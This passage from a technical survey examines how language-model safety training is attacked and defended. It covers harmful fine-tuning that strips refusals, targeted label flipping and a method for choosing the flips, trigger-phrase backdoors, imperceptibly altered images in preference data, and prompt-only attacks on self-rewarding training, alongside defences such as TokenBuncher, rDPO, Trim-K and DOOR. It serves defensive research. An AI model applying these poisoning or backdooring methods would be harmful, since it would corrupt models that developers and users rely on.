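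TokenBuncher's second component, the Token Noiser, flattens that order. On harmful requests, it trains the model towards a target that gives the refusal token a probability of $1-\lambda$ and splits the remaining $\lambda$ (set to 0.01) randomly among all other tokens in the vocabulary. The split changes at every step, so on average the other tokens get equal, tiny shares. The model still refuses in fluent sentences because these tokens almost never appear. But an attack that lowers the refusal's probability now spreads that probability over random tokens, and the text becomes incoherent.

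The noise raises entropy slightly while the reward lowers it. After an initial phase with the reward alone, training therefore alternates between the two.

Feng and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen2.5-7B. In the last two rows, the attacker rewards high entropy as well as harm, in an attempt to undo the defence directly. All figures are percentages after the attack:

| Defence | Harmful score, HarmBench | Harmful score, StrongREJECT | GSM8K | WMDP-evil |
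|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 78.6 | 89.2 | 65.3 |
| Direct entropy minimisation | 40.5 | 42.5 | not given | 56.4 |
| Entropy as reward, no noise | 1.25 | 2.2 | 89.0 | 46.7 |
| Full TokenBuncher | 0.75 | 0.3 | 68.8 | 8.0 |
| No noise, attacker also rewards entropy | 44.75 | 71.9 | 87.8 | 39.2 |
| Full TokenBuncher, attacker also rewards entropy | 0.2 | 1.6 | 58.4 | 6.6 |

Using entropy as a reward accounted for nearly all of the defence's effect on the harmful score under the ordinary attack. When the attacker changed the objective, the defence failed almost completely without the noise.

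The model in the third row gave harmful answers to about 1% of HarmBench's requests, yet answered 47% of the malicious multiple-choice questions correctly. A developer who looked only at the harmful score would have considered the model safe. With the noise added, accuracy on those questions dropped to 8%.

The noise also explains the lower mathematics scores. An attacker who trains the hardened model ends up with one that solves 69% of GSM8K's problems instead of 89%. That is a real loss, but the model is still usable, so the "collapse" that Feng and colleagues describe is partial. The protection in this test comes mainly from the model's failure to give harmful answers and less from its loss of general skill.

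### Results against ordinary attacks

Feng and colleagues report that TokenBuncher reduced the harmful score by 52.4% on average, compared with 6.4% for earlier defences. The gap appears even larger in their detailed results. Averaged over three models, four reinforcement-learning algorithms and two benchmarks, the harmful score after an attack was about 63% with no defence, 57% with the four earlier defences and 0.6% with TokenBuncher.

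Those earlier methods harden a model against SFT. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), for instance, describes Booster as penalising the drop in harmful loss after one simulated step of harmful training. Reinforcement learning never trains on a fixed set of harmful texts, so such a defence is designed for a different attack. In Feng and colleagues' runs, Booster and the other three methods lost their protective effect within 50 training steps.

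TokenBuncher had little effect on ordinary use. Before any attack, it changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 89.4% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 70.4% to 72.8% on MATH. On XSTest, which measures over-refusal, the share of safe prompts the model answered fell from 98.4% to 96.0%. All four earlier defences did worse on XSTest, and with them Qwen2.5-7B answered at most 80% of the safe prompts. The defended 3B model also learned an arithmetic puzzle through SFT and school mathematics through reinforcement learning about as well as the undefended one. It still resisted a harmful attack after this training, which matters to a provider that lets customers fine-tune the hardened model.

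### Attackers who adapt

A defence that works against an ordinary attack can still fail once the attacker knows about it, so Feng and colleagues varied their attacks on Qwen2.5-7B. The harmful score never rose above about 3% with more varied sampling, and it stayed below 2% in attacks up to five times as long (a later section covers longer training as a test). Attacks that hid some harmful requests among mostly harmless training data also failed.

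Changing the requests was more effective for the attacker. The defence held against new questions or unusual language, but harmful scores rose to about 14% when the requests differed most in form from the defender's data. The theory predicts this weakness, since the bound depends on low entropy for both the attacker's and the defender's requests.

Feng and colleagues added some requests of the new kind to the hardening data and trained a little further, and the harmful score fell to 0.5% or less. They think it is reasonable to expect a large developer to use broader data. That is fair for a fine-tuning service, because the provider can keep updating its own copy of the model. A developer who has released the weights can't update the copies other people hold, and an attacker can take their time looking for a gap. The 14% figure is therefore more relevant to open weights, while 0.5% is what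 a service could reach after discovering the gap.

Running SFT first is a more basic challenge because the bound does not apply to SFT, which trains on text from the attacker rather than the model's own samples. The less probable a token is, the larger its SFT gradient, so making harmful tokens rare does not protect the model from being taught them.

When Feng and colleagues ran harmful SFT before reinforcement learning, the attacker could regain harmful behaviour, but the model also got worse at mathematics. They strengthened this effect by adding the loss from SEAM, a hardening method that makes learning harmful answers damage general ability. Even a small amount of SFT then substantially reduced the model's ability. To match the harmful score of an undefended model after an attack, the attacker had to accept a much less capable model.

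Whether that is good enough depends on the harm. An attacker who wants help with a difficult technical task gains little from a model that can no longer reason, but one who wants threats or abuse may not care. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still get harmful-sounding text by sacrificing capability, and they warn against treating the method as a "silver bullet".

The team that built TokenBuncher ran all of these tests, and every attack in them involves training. In a harder, independent test of SEAM, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that attacks requiring no training succeeded against models hardened with it. TokenBuncher also leaves a model's harmful knowledge largely in place until someone tries to train the model, so an independent team should test TokenBuncher against the same attacks before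 a developer relies on it for released weights.

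## Poisoned preference data and losses built to withstand it

A data contributor controls only some of the preference pairs, so the developer can choose a loss that limits the damage from bad ones. How well this works depends on what the contributor changed. Most of the theory covers contributors who swap labels, but two attacks published in late 2026 work without changing any labels.

### What one flipped pair does

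Label flipping swaps the preferred and dispreferred responses in an existing pair and leaves the text alone. An earlier section gave the DPO gradient under both labellings. Let $y_w$ be the response that is really better, and let $b = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. The correctly labelled pair contributes $-\beta\sigma(-m)\,b$ to the gradient and the flipped pair contributes $+\beta\sigma(m)\,b$, so the flip changes the gradient by

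$$\beta\,\sigma(m)\,b + \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,b = \beta b,$$

because $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$ sum to one.

The size of this change does not depend on the margin, but the relative weight of correct and flipped pairs does. At a margin of 3, a correct pair has a weight of about 0.05 and a flipped pair about 0.95, so one flipped pair cancels roughly twenty similar correct ones.

Even so, random flips do limited harm. Suppose a dataset contains many nearly identical pairs and a share $\varepsilon$ of them have flipped labels. Training settles at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, where the gradients from the correct and flipped labels cancel. That margin is 2.9 when 5% of the labels are wrong and 0.8 when 30% are wrong. It shrinks as the share of wrong labels grows, but the model ranks the worse response higher only when more than half the labels are wrong.

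An attacker who chooses which preference labels to flip needs to flip only a majority of the labels for the targeted kind of request. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 10,000 pairs concern one kind of harmful request. Flipping 100 labels at random would reverse about one of those pairs, whereas targeting them would reverse all 100 and teach the model to comply with that kind of request, with 99% of the dataset's labels still correct.

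### Choosing flips as a sparse approximation problem

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how an attacker could choose the flips for any target. They analysed DPO with log-linear policies, which have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\psi(x,y)^\top\theta\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(\psi(x,y')^\top\theta\big)}.$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed vector of features describing a prompt and a response, with norm at most 1, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. Such a policy resembles a language model with everything frozen except a final scoring layer, but it picks whole responses from a list instead of writing them token by token.

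With fixed features, the denominator cancels when the two responses are compared, and $b$ becomes $\psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$, which is constant. Flipping pair $i$ therefore adds the same vector $v_i = \beta\big[\psi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \psi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]$ to the gradient throughout training. In a real language model, $b$ changes as the weights change, so an attacker could not calculate the effect of a flip once and rely on it for the whole of training.

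The attacker first picks the parameters $\theta^\dagger$ that training should end up with. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at that point. Yang and colleagues add a small penalty for moving away from the reference parameters, which gives the loss a single minimum, where the gradient is zero. To put the minimum at $\theta^\dagger$, the attacker must find flips whose vectors cancel $g^\dagger$:

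$$\min_{F}\ |F| \quad \text{such that} \quad \Big\lVert g^\dagger + \sum_{i \in F} v_i \Big\rVert \le \delta.$$

$F$ is the set of flipped pairs, and $\delta$ is the error the attacker will accept. If the loss has curvature of at least $c$ everywhere, training ends within $\delta/c$ of the target. Choosing $F$ is a sparse approximation problem, which means building a given vector from as few items as possible from a fixed collection. Each pair is either flipped or not, and the problem is NP-hard in general.

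The paper offers two ways to search for a solution. One turns the problem into finding a nearby point in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). It finds the smallest set of flips when a penalty setting falls in the right range, but the cost grows quickly with the number of pairs. The other is greedy and repeatedly adds the pair whose vector lines up best with what remains of the target. It provably finds the right $K$ flips if

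$$\mu < \frac{\min_i \lVert v_i \rVert}{(2K-1)\,\max_i \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

and the error is small enough. The coherence $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two of the vectors. For ten flips and vectors of equal length, $\mu$ must be below 0.053. A real preference dataset is unlikely to satisfy this, since two near-duplicate pairs are enough to bring $\mu$ close to 1. The greedy search can still succeed when the condition fails, and in tests on synthetic data its accuracy declined only gradually.

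On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), both searches recovered a planted set of 7 flips among 50 pairs. The lattice search took 0.69 seconds and the greedy search about 0.0001 seconds. The policy retrained on the flipped data was about 19 times further from the clean policy than from the target.

These tests show that the searches can find a solution when a small one exists. Yang and colleagues guaranteed that one did by choosing the flips first and defining the target as the result of those flips. A real attacker would start from a goal, such as making a model comply with harmful requests, and might find that no small set of flips achieves it.

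The attacker in this analysis also knows far more than most contributors would. To calculate $g^\dagger$, the attacker needs the features, every pair in the dataset with its label, and the training settings. An insider, or a labelling company that handles the whole dataset, is more likely to have all of this than someone who submits a few hundred pairs to a public collection.

### When K flips cannot succeed

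The same geometry sets a minimum number of flips for the attacker. Each vector $v_i$ has length at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least $(\lVert g^\dagger \rVert - \delta)/2\beta$ flips. The loss in this analysis is a sum over all pairs, so $g^\dagger$ grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, and so does the minimum number of flips for a given target. Nika and colleagues earlier proved a similar result for attackers who add new pairs instead of flipping existing ones.

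A lower $\beta$ makes each flip weaker, but it also changes $g^\dagger$, so the formula is no reason to lower $\beta$ as a defence.

Two sharper conditions rule out any successful attack with $K$ flips or fewer, whatever search the attacker uses. Either one is enough:

$$\lVert g^\dagger \rVert - \delta > \sqrt{K}\,\lVert V \rVert, \qquad \big(\lVert g^\dagger \rVert - \delta\big)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

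$V$ is the matrix with the vectors $v_i$ as its columns, $\lVert V \rVert$ is its largest singular value, and $B$ is the length of the longest $v_i$. The second condition comes from expanding the squared length of a sum of $K$ vectors, which gives $K$ squared lengths, each at most $B^2$, and $K(K-1)$ products between different vectors, each at most $\mu B^2$. Similar pairs help the attacker because their effects add up. With $B = 1$, a hundred flips can cover a distance of at most 10 if all the vectors are perpendicular, 46 if $\mu$ is 0.2, and 100 if they all point the same way.

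A developer would have trouble using these conditions as a safety certificate. They apply to one target at a time, and the developer doesn't know which target an attacker has chosen. The developer can compute $\lVert V \rVert$, $B$ and $\mu$ from poisoned data, since a flip only reverses the sign of a column, but $g^\dagger$ depends on the true labels, which the developer is unsure of. Even if both conditions fail, an attack may not exist.

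### IPO and rDPO

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the margin a target to reach:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{m}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

The loss is lowest when the margin is exactly one half. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, this margin corresponds to a gain of 5 units of log-probability. The DPO example in an earlier section reached 31 units and could have gone further.

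IPO does not rely on the Bradley-Terry model, and its target keeps the model near its reference even when every label agrees. But it has no guarantee against poisoning. If an attacker flips every pair on some topic, the model still learns the wrong preference, and IPO only limits how strong that preference becomes. IPO is also more exposed than DPO to flipped pairs that the model very firmly ranks the right way. A pair's weight in the gradient has a fixed upper limit in DPO but grows with the pair's distance from the target in IPO, so these pairs get very large weights.

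Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), corrects for random mistakes. It assumes that each label is wrong with the same probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, and that the developer knows $\varepsilon$, which must be below one half. With $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ as the ordinary DPO loss for a pair, the corrected loss is

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

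This works because the average over the possible flips equals the loss on clean data. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is right and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label is wrong, and $\ell(m)$ and $\ell(-m)$ swap. In the average, the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel, leaving $\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big]\ell(m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)$, and dividing by the denominator $1-2\varepsilon$ gives $\ell(m)$.

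That guarantee holds on average over random flips and gives no protection against flips an attacker selects. The weight on each pair in the rDPO gradient is $\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, which is the DPO weight plus a constant. A flip therefore changes the gradient by $\beta b/(1-2\varepsilon)$ instead of $\beta b$. If the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.3, each flip changes the gradient 2.5 times as much as in DPO. Random flips leave enough correct pairs of the same kind to offset this, but an attacker can flip nearly all the pairs of one kind.

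Another side effect of the constant is that the rDPO weight never approaches zero, as the DPO weight can, so training keeps lowering the probability of the dispreferred response. When that response is a refusal to a harmless request, this could worsen the drop in refusals described earlier.

### How the losses did in PoisonBench

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran an early comparison of these losses on poisoned data in *PoisonBench*. Their attack plants a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. In some pairs, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels according to one quality, such as helpfulness. They then trained Llama 2 7B with five losses and scored the results with a reward model.

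The table compares each poisoned model with one trained on clean data. The last column gives the size of the change in either direction, and the other two give the fall in score:

| Loss | Fall in helpfulness, with trigger | Fall in harmlessness, with trigger | Change in helpfulness, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.2 | 22.7 | 12.3 |
| IPO | 29.5 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| rDPO | 37.7 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
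| SimPO | 32.9 | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.3 | 19.6 | 9.0 |

IPO resisted the backdoor best, and Fu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it overfits less than DPO. But the IPO model also changed the most when the trigger was absent, so some of the poison's effect may have spread to ordinary prompts. rDPO did about as well as DPO overall, which is expected because it corrects for random errors and these were deliberate. Two other preference losses, SimPO and SLiC-HF, were also close to DPO. All of these results come from one older model.

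The choice of model mattered at least as much. In a second attack, Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the data by editing preferred responses to mention a particular company or political topic. Averaged over four such targets, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others.

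They also found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises linearly with the share of poisoned data, and concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect. Their formula seems not to support this for Llama 3 8B and the target "Tesla", where it gives a mention rate of about 0.3% with 1% poisoned data, 4.5% with 3%, and 79% with 5%. In that case, a developer who kept the poisoned share at 1% would have avoided nearly all the damage.

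A backdoor also makes testing a model after training less useful. In most of these experiments, the poisoned models scored within 2 points of clean ones when the trigger was absent, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the change. Searching for known triggers would not have been enough either. In one experiment the triggers were the years 2024 and 2025, but the poisoned models were also much less helpful when the prompt gave the year as 2026 or 2027, which had never appeared in training.

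### A defence against at most K chosen flips

PoisonBench measured which losses happened to resist an attack. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposed a DPO method designed for label flips chosen by an attacker. The developer supplies only an upper limit $K$ on the number of flips and does not need to know which pairs were flipped.

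The method uses their earlier result that a flip changes the gradient by a fixed vector. The length of that vector is the pair's impact score,

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert \psi(x_i,y_{w,i}) - \psi(x_i,y_{l,i}) \rVert,$$

which is the same whether or not the label is correct. Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the remaining $N-K$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Trim-}K} = \frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{i:\,r(i) > K} \ell(m_i),$$

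where $r(i)$ is the pair's rank by impact, with 1 the highest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives those in the top $K$ a weight of $\exp\big(-(K+1-r(i))/\tau\big)$, so that the highest-ranked pairs count least. A small $\tau$ makes it behave like Trim-K and a large one like ordinary DPO. Either version can include a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$ for moving away from the reference parameters.

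For any attack with at most $K$ flips, the gradient in Trim-K differs from the gradient of DPO on clean data by at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{clean data lost}} + \underbrace{\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}}_{\text{flips that remain}},$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest score. If training also stays within a bounded region and the remaining data constrain every direction in which the parameters move, the trained policy stays within a fixed distance of the clean one, however long training lasts. The proof covers log-linear policies only.

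This bound does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. In ordinary DPO, $K$ flips can change the average gradient by at most $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}$. The first term of the Trim-K bound already includes that sum, and the other terms are positive, so the Trim-K bound is always larger. If every pair has the same score $s$ and $K$ is 30% of the data, the bound is $0.3s$ for ordinary DPO and about $1.03s$ for Trim-K. Trimming can still do better in practice, because the first term is a pessimistic estimate of what the removed pairs would have contributed to the gradient. It does better when the gradients of those pairs are similar to the rest. Yang and colleagues note that the theorem does not rank methods.

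The case for trimming therefore rests on experiments. They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 SHP pairs, with sentence embeddings as features, and flipped 30% of the labels. The measure is the KL divergence from a policy trained on clean data, so zero is best:

| Attack | Method | Divergence from clean policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flips on the highest-impact pairs | DPO | 0.155 |
| | Soft-Trim-K | 0.064 |
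| | Trim-K | 0.018 |
| Flips chosen by the greedy search | DPO with penalty | 0.130 |
| | Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.123 |
| | Trim-K with penalty | 0.118 |

The first attack concentrated its flips on the pairs that Trim-K deletes, so Trim-K was almost guaranteed to succeed. The second attack is the fairer test because its flips were aimed at a particular target and did not cluster among the highest scores. In that test, trimming reduced the divergence by 9% compared with the penalty alone.

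A flip rate of 30% is also far above what most contributors could manage, and the paper calls it a stress test. Across three datasets, the versions with a penalty beat DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The developer also has to guess $K$, and guessing too low voids the guarantee, while guessing too high discards more good data.

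Trimming may work especially poorly for refusal training. Pairs whose two responses differ most get the highest scores, and a refusal usually differs greatly from a harmful answer. Trim-K could therefore delete the clearest safety examples and keep pairs of similar responses. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of similar refusals made models refuse less. Nobody has tested Trim-K on refusals in a full language model, and Yang and colleagues report only preliminary experiments with small nonlinear policies.

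### Correct labels on altered images

Both rDPO and Trim-K assume that poisoned pairs are mislabelled. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that take images as well as text by contributing correctly labelled pairs whose images they had altered in ways that are hard for a person to notice. A poisoned pair might show a blue car, with "blue" correctly preferred to "red". After training on such pairs, the model called red cars blue.

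The attack works through the gradient. The vector $b$ for a pair depends on the image as well as the two answers, so altering the image slightly can change the direction of $b$. Jian and Yang adjusted each image until training on its correct pair would also push the model towards the wrong answer on a different set of images. The attacker does not have to alter those other images when the model is in use.

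They compared this with plain label flipping on Qwen3-VL-2B. The last three columns show how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer on new, unaltered images, in per cent:

| Task | Share of data poisoned | Flipped labels | Altered images | Random noise in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a politician | 2% | 83.8 | 79.8 | 2.5 |
| Colour of a car | 5% | 64.0 | 66.5 | 0.0 |
| Colour of a traffic light | 2% | 98.5 | 98.0 | 1.0 |

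Altering images was about as effective as flipping labels, and the models still answered correctly on images of the kind used as poison. The attacker needs the weights of the starting model to craft the images, but not necessarily those of the model that the developer trains. Images made for Qwen3-VL-2B raised the rate of wrong answers in three other models by 12 to 59 percentage points. The tasks measure wrong answers rather than refusals, so the paper does not show whether altered images could make a model comply with harmful requests.

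Standard defences for images helped only sometimes. JPEG compression largely stopped the attack on car colours, but the other two attacks still worked with enough poisoned data. Random cropping and resizing raised the amount of poison the attacker needed. Jian and Yang also tried to filter out suspicious images by their features. Discarding the most suspicious 10% of the data caught at most 13% of the poisoned images, while discarding 10% at random would catch about 10%.

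Switching to IPO or rDPO is unlikely to solve the problem, although the paper tested only standard DPO. At the first training step every margin is zero, so the gradients of DPO, IPO and rDPO differ only by a constant factor. Images crafted against DPO at the starting model therefore push a model trained with IPO or rDPO in the same direction. The gradients differ more later in training, and IPO's target margin might limit how strongly the model learns the wrong preference.

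### When the model grades its own answers

Self-rewarding training uses no outside labels. The model writes several answers to each prompt, judges them, and trains on the resulting preference pairs, usually with a form of DPO. The updated model then writes and judges the answers in the next round. A contributor can supply only prompts.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, showed that training can be attacked through the prompts alone. One attack concentrates training on questions where the model's judgements disagree most with those of an outside judge, GPT-5. The other adds short prompt openings that make the model overrate its own answers. They tested both on safety questions and measured answer quality by GPT-5's average score.

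Their most striking figures are for Llama 3.2 3B, but the attacks caused only a small part of its decline. After three rounds, its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% with clean prompts, to 39.9% under the first attack and to 32.1% under the second, so the attacks account for only about 6 and 13 points of the drop. The larger models are better evidence of the attacks' effect, because self-rewarding training improved them with clean prompts and made them worse under attack.

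In a control experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Zhu and colleagues corrupted some of the model's initial judgements so that only 72% agreed with GPT-5. They then compared ordinary self-rewarding training with a version in which a frozen copy of the original model did the judging. Both versions had the same first update. Over the next two rounds, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points when the model judged itself and by 0.1 points with the frozen judge. When only 17% of the initial judgements were right, quality fell by a further 48.8 and 6.0 points, respectively. Most of the later damage therefore came from the judge getting worse along with the answers.

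In this setting, training improved the model when at least 85% of its initial judgements agreed with GPT-5's. At 81% agreement, the model gained almost nothing, and at 72% it lost 13 points over three rounds. The threshold differs between models and tasks.

Their defence, projection decoupling, tries to stop updates to the answers from changing the judge. At the start of each round, it takes a small fixed set of questions and answers and computes the gradient of the model's verdict on each. These gradients span the directions in which a small update would change the verdicts. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, each training gradient $g$ becomes

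$$\hat{g} = g - \alpha\, Q Q^\top g.$$

The term $QQ^\top g$ is the part of the update that would affect the verdicts, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to remove. Zhu and colleagues used 16 questions and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, which removes half.

Under attack, the defence raised answer quality after three rounds by 2.9 to 34.5 points, depending on the model and the attack. The largest gain was for Llama 3.2 3B under the second attack, from 32.1% to 66.6%. With clean prompts, the defence lowered the three stronger models' scores by at most 0.3 points and raised Llama 3.2 3B's from 45.4% to 84.4%.

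None of those results for Llama 3.2 3B reached the 88.6% it had before training. Qwen 2.5 7B also fell, from 86.6% to 81.7% under the first attack with the defence on, so the developer would have done better not to train at all. A frozen judge ended at 79.4%, almost as good and much simpler, though it needs a second copy of the model and cannot improve. Projection decoupling also cannot correct a judge that is wrong from the start, because it preserves the verdicts the model already gives.

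### What a data owner should check

Each loss depends on something that the developer has to establish separately:

| Method | What must be true | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Most labels are right on every topic that matters | Flips concentrated on one topic |
| IPO | The same, though errors have a limited target | The same, with a weaker wrong preference |
| rDPO | Flips are random, at a known rate below one half | Chosen flips |
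| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | At most $K$ flips, fixed features, and high-impact pairs that the model can do without | A wrong $K$, or altered text or images |
| Projection decoupling | The model's own judgements are good at the start | A judge that is already unreliable |

Relabelling a random sample gives an estimate of $\varepsilon$ for rDPO, but it can miss a small attack. If 300 relabelled pairs contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,600 flips in a dataset of 160,000 pairs. An attacker could put all of them on one topic. The owner should therefore also sample within each topic and from each contributor, and check the pairs with the highest impact scores. Correcting the bad pairs by hand and keeping the good ones avoids Trim-K's drawback of discarding clean data.

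Refusal training allows a more thorough check, because software can usually distinguish a refusal from an answer. The owner can list every pair in which the preferred response complies with a harmful request, and read them all if there are few. The owner may also want to count the pairs in which the prompt is harmless and the dispreferred response is a refusal. Those labels may be correct, but Yoon and colleagues showed that training on such pairs alone can remove refusals of harmful requests.

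Reading the labels does not reveal altered images. If the owner can get the original files from a trusted source, comparing them with the contributed copies would expose any alteration. Otherwise the owner has to decide whether to trust the contributor, because neither filtering nor preprocessing was reliable in Jian and Yang's tests.

In self-rewarding training, the owner should have an outside judge score a sample of the model's current answers before the first round and after each later one, and check how well those scores agree with the model's own. The answers need to be current because the model may judge its old answers well and its new ones badly. If agreement drops, the owner can stop and return to the previous round's weights before the errors enter another set of training pairs.

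## Changing the loss when the defender runs the training

A developer who is teaching a model to refuse can choose any loss. A provider running a customer's fine-tuning job can also change the loss, as long as the customer's task remains learnable. The developer's loss is applied before release, and researchers mostly test it against harmful prompts, whereas the provider's loss has to preserve the model's safety while it trains on a possibly hostile customer's data.

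### Why DPO may be a weak teacher of refusals

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO suits refusal training poorly, even when every label is right. When a refusal is preferred to a harmful answer, DPO raises the refusal's probability and lowers the harmful answer's with the same weight, $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, the value they used, the margin reaches 3 if the harmful answer loses 6 units of log-probability and the refusal gains none. The weight has then dropped from 0.5 to 0.05, so training on the pair nearly stops before the refusal has become any likelier. This shrinking weight was also an earlier section's explanation for why DPO did little damage when the preferred response was another model's harmful answer.

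Their second objection is that DPO ranks two responses and ignores all the others. Probability taken from one harmful answer can go to a different harmful answer, or to nonsense. Razin and colleagues saw this when training models with DPO on pairs of refusals made them refuse less. In a related result, Zhao and colleagues found that when a response had already begun harmfully, their DPO-trained model gave the words of a refusal less probability than the original model did.

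DPO can fail at this task in the way the argument describes, but it doesn't have to. Razin and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing pairs with dissimilar responses.

### Two goals in one loss

Zhao and colleagues' replacement, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), trains the refusal and the harmful answer separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, y_{l,\le k}) - \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta r_l)\right].$$

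Here $r_l$ is the harmful answer's log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under the reference model. The first term is SFT on refusals, except that the prompt is followed by the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, $y_{l,\le k}$, with $k$ varying at random, and the model has to continue with a refusal. An ordinary safety-trained model tends to keep complying once it has started, and these examples teach it to stop partway.

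The second term, negative preference optimisation (NPO), makes the model unlearn the harmful answer by lowering its probability relative to the reference model. Without a limit, this could continue indefinitely and wreck the model. The gradient shows how NPO avoids that. Leaving out the harmful beginning for simplicity,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + 2\sigma(\beta r_l)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

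The weight on the harmful answer starts at 1 and falls to about 0.09 after that answer has lost 6 units, while the weight on the refusal stays at 1. The SFT term also lowers the probability of every response other than the refusal, which partly addresses the second objection to DPO.

ORPO also has an SFT term that doesn't fade, and it did a lot of damage when the preferred answers were harmful, as an earlier section showed. DOOR would presumably be an effective attack too if someone swapped its labels.

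The weighted version, W-DOOR, puts more emphasis on the tokens that turn a response into a refusal. It multiplies the loss on each refusal token by

$$w_t = \left(\frac{p^*_t}{p^{\text{ref}}_t}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

$p^*_t$ is the probability that a safer model gives to the token, $p^{\text{ref}}_t$ is the reference model's probability for it, and $\tau$, set to 5, softens the differences. If the safer model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.02, the ratio is 30 and the weight is about 2. A token with the same probability under both models has a weight of 1. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a DPO-trained model as the safer one, so DPO still helps to identify the important tokens.

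Both versions also include ordinary SFT on harmless instructions, to preserve the model's general ability.

### How DOOR performed

Zhao and colleagues attacked the trained models through prompts in four ways. They supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, added an optimised string to the request (GCG), used automatically written jailbreaks (AutoDAN), or led up to the request over several turns. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. HellaSwag is a test of common-sense reasoning:

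| Training | Harmful beginning | GCG | AutoDAN | Several turns | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 57.7 |
| SFT with harmful beginnings | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 56.4 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 56.5 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 | 57.3 |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 57.4 |

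Most of the protection against harmful beginnings came from the training examples, since plain SFT on them cut attack success from 54.7% to 7.1%. Unlearning gave a modest further gain against the two automated attacks, and token weighting added a little more. None of the output-based losses helped much against attacks spread over several turns. Representation rerouting, an existing defence that alters a model's internal activity on harmful requests, beat W-DOOR on three of the four attacks.

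The over-refusal results are harder to interpret. W-DOOR raised Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate on XSTest from 42.2% to 44.0%, but *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) found that the original Gemma refused only 2 of 100 harmless XSTest prompts. The 42.2% and 44.0% figures may also cover XSTest's unsafe prompts, which a model should refuse.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's test of W-DOOR is less favourable. Across ten ways of rewording harmful requests, W-DOOR lowered the average success rate of attacks on Gemma only from 41.6% to 35.4%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2 to 9 in 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such over-refusal occurs because harmful answers often open with innocuous words, so the model may learn to refuse after such openings. In their own runs, over-refusal declined with longer training.

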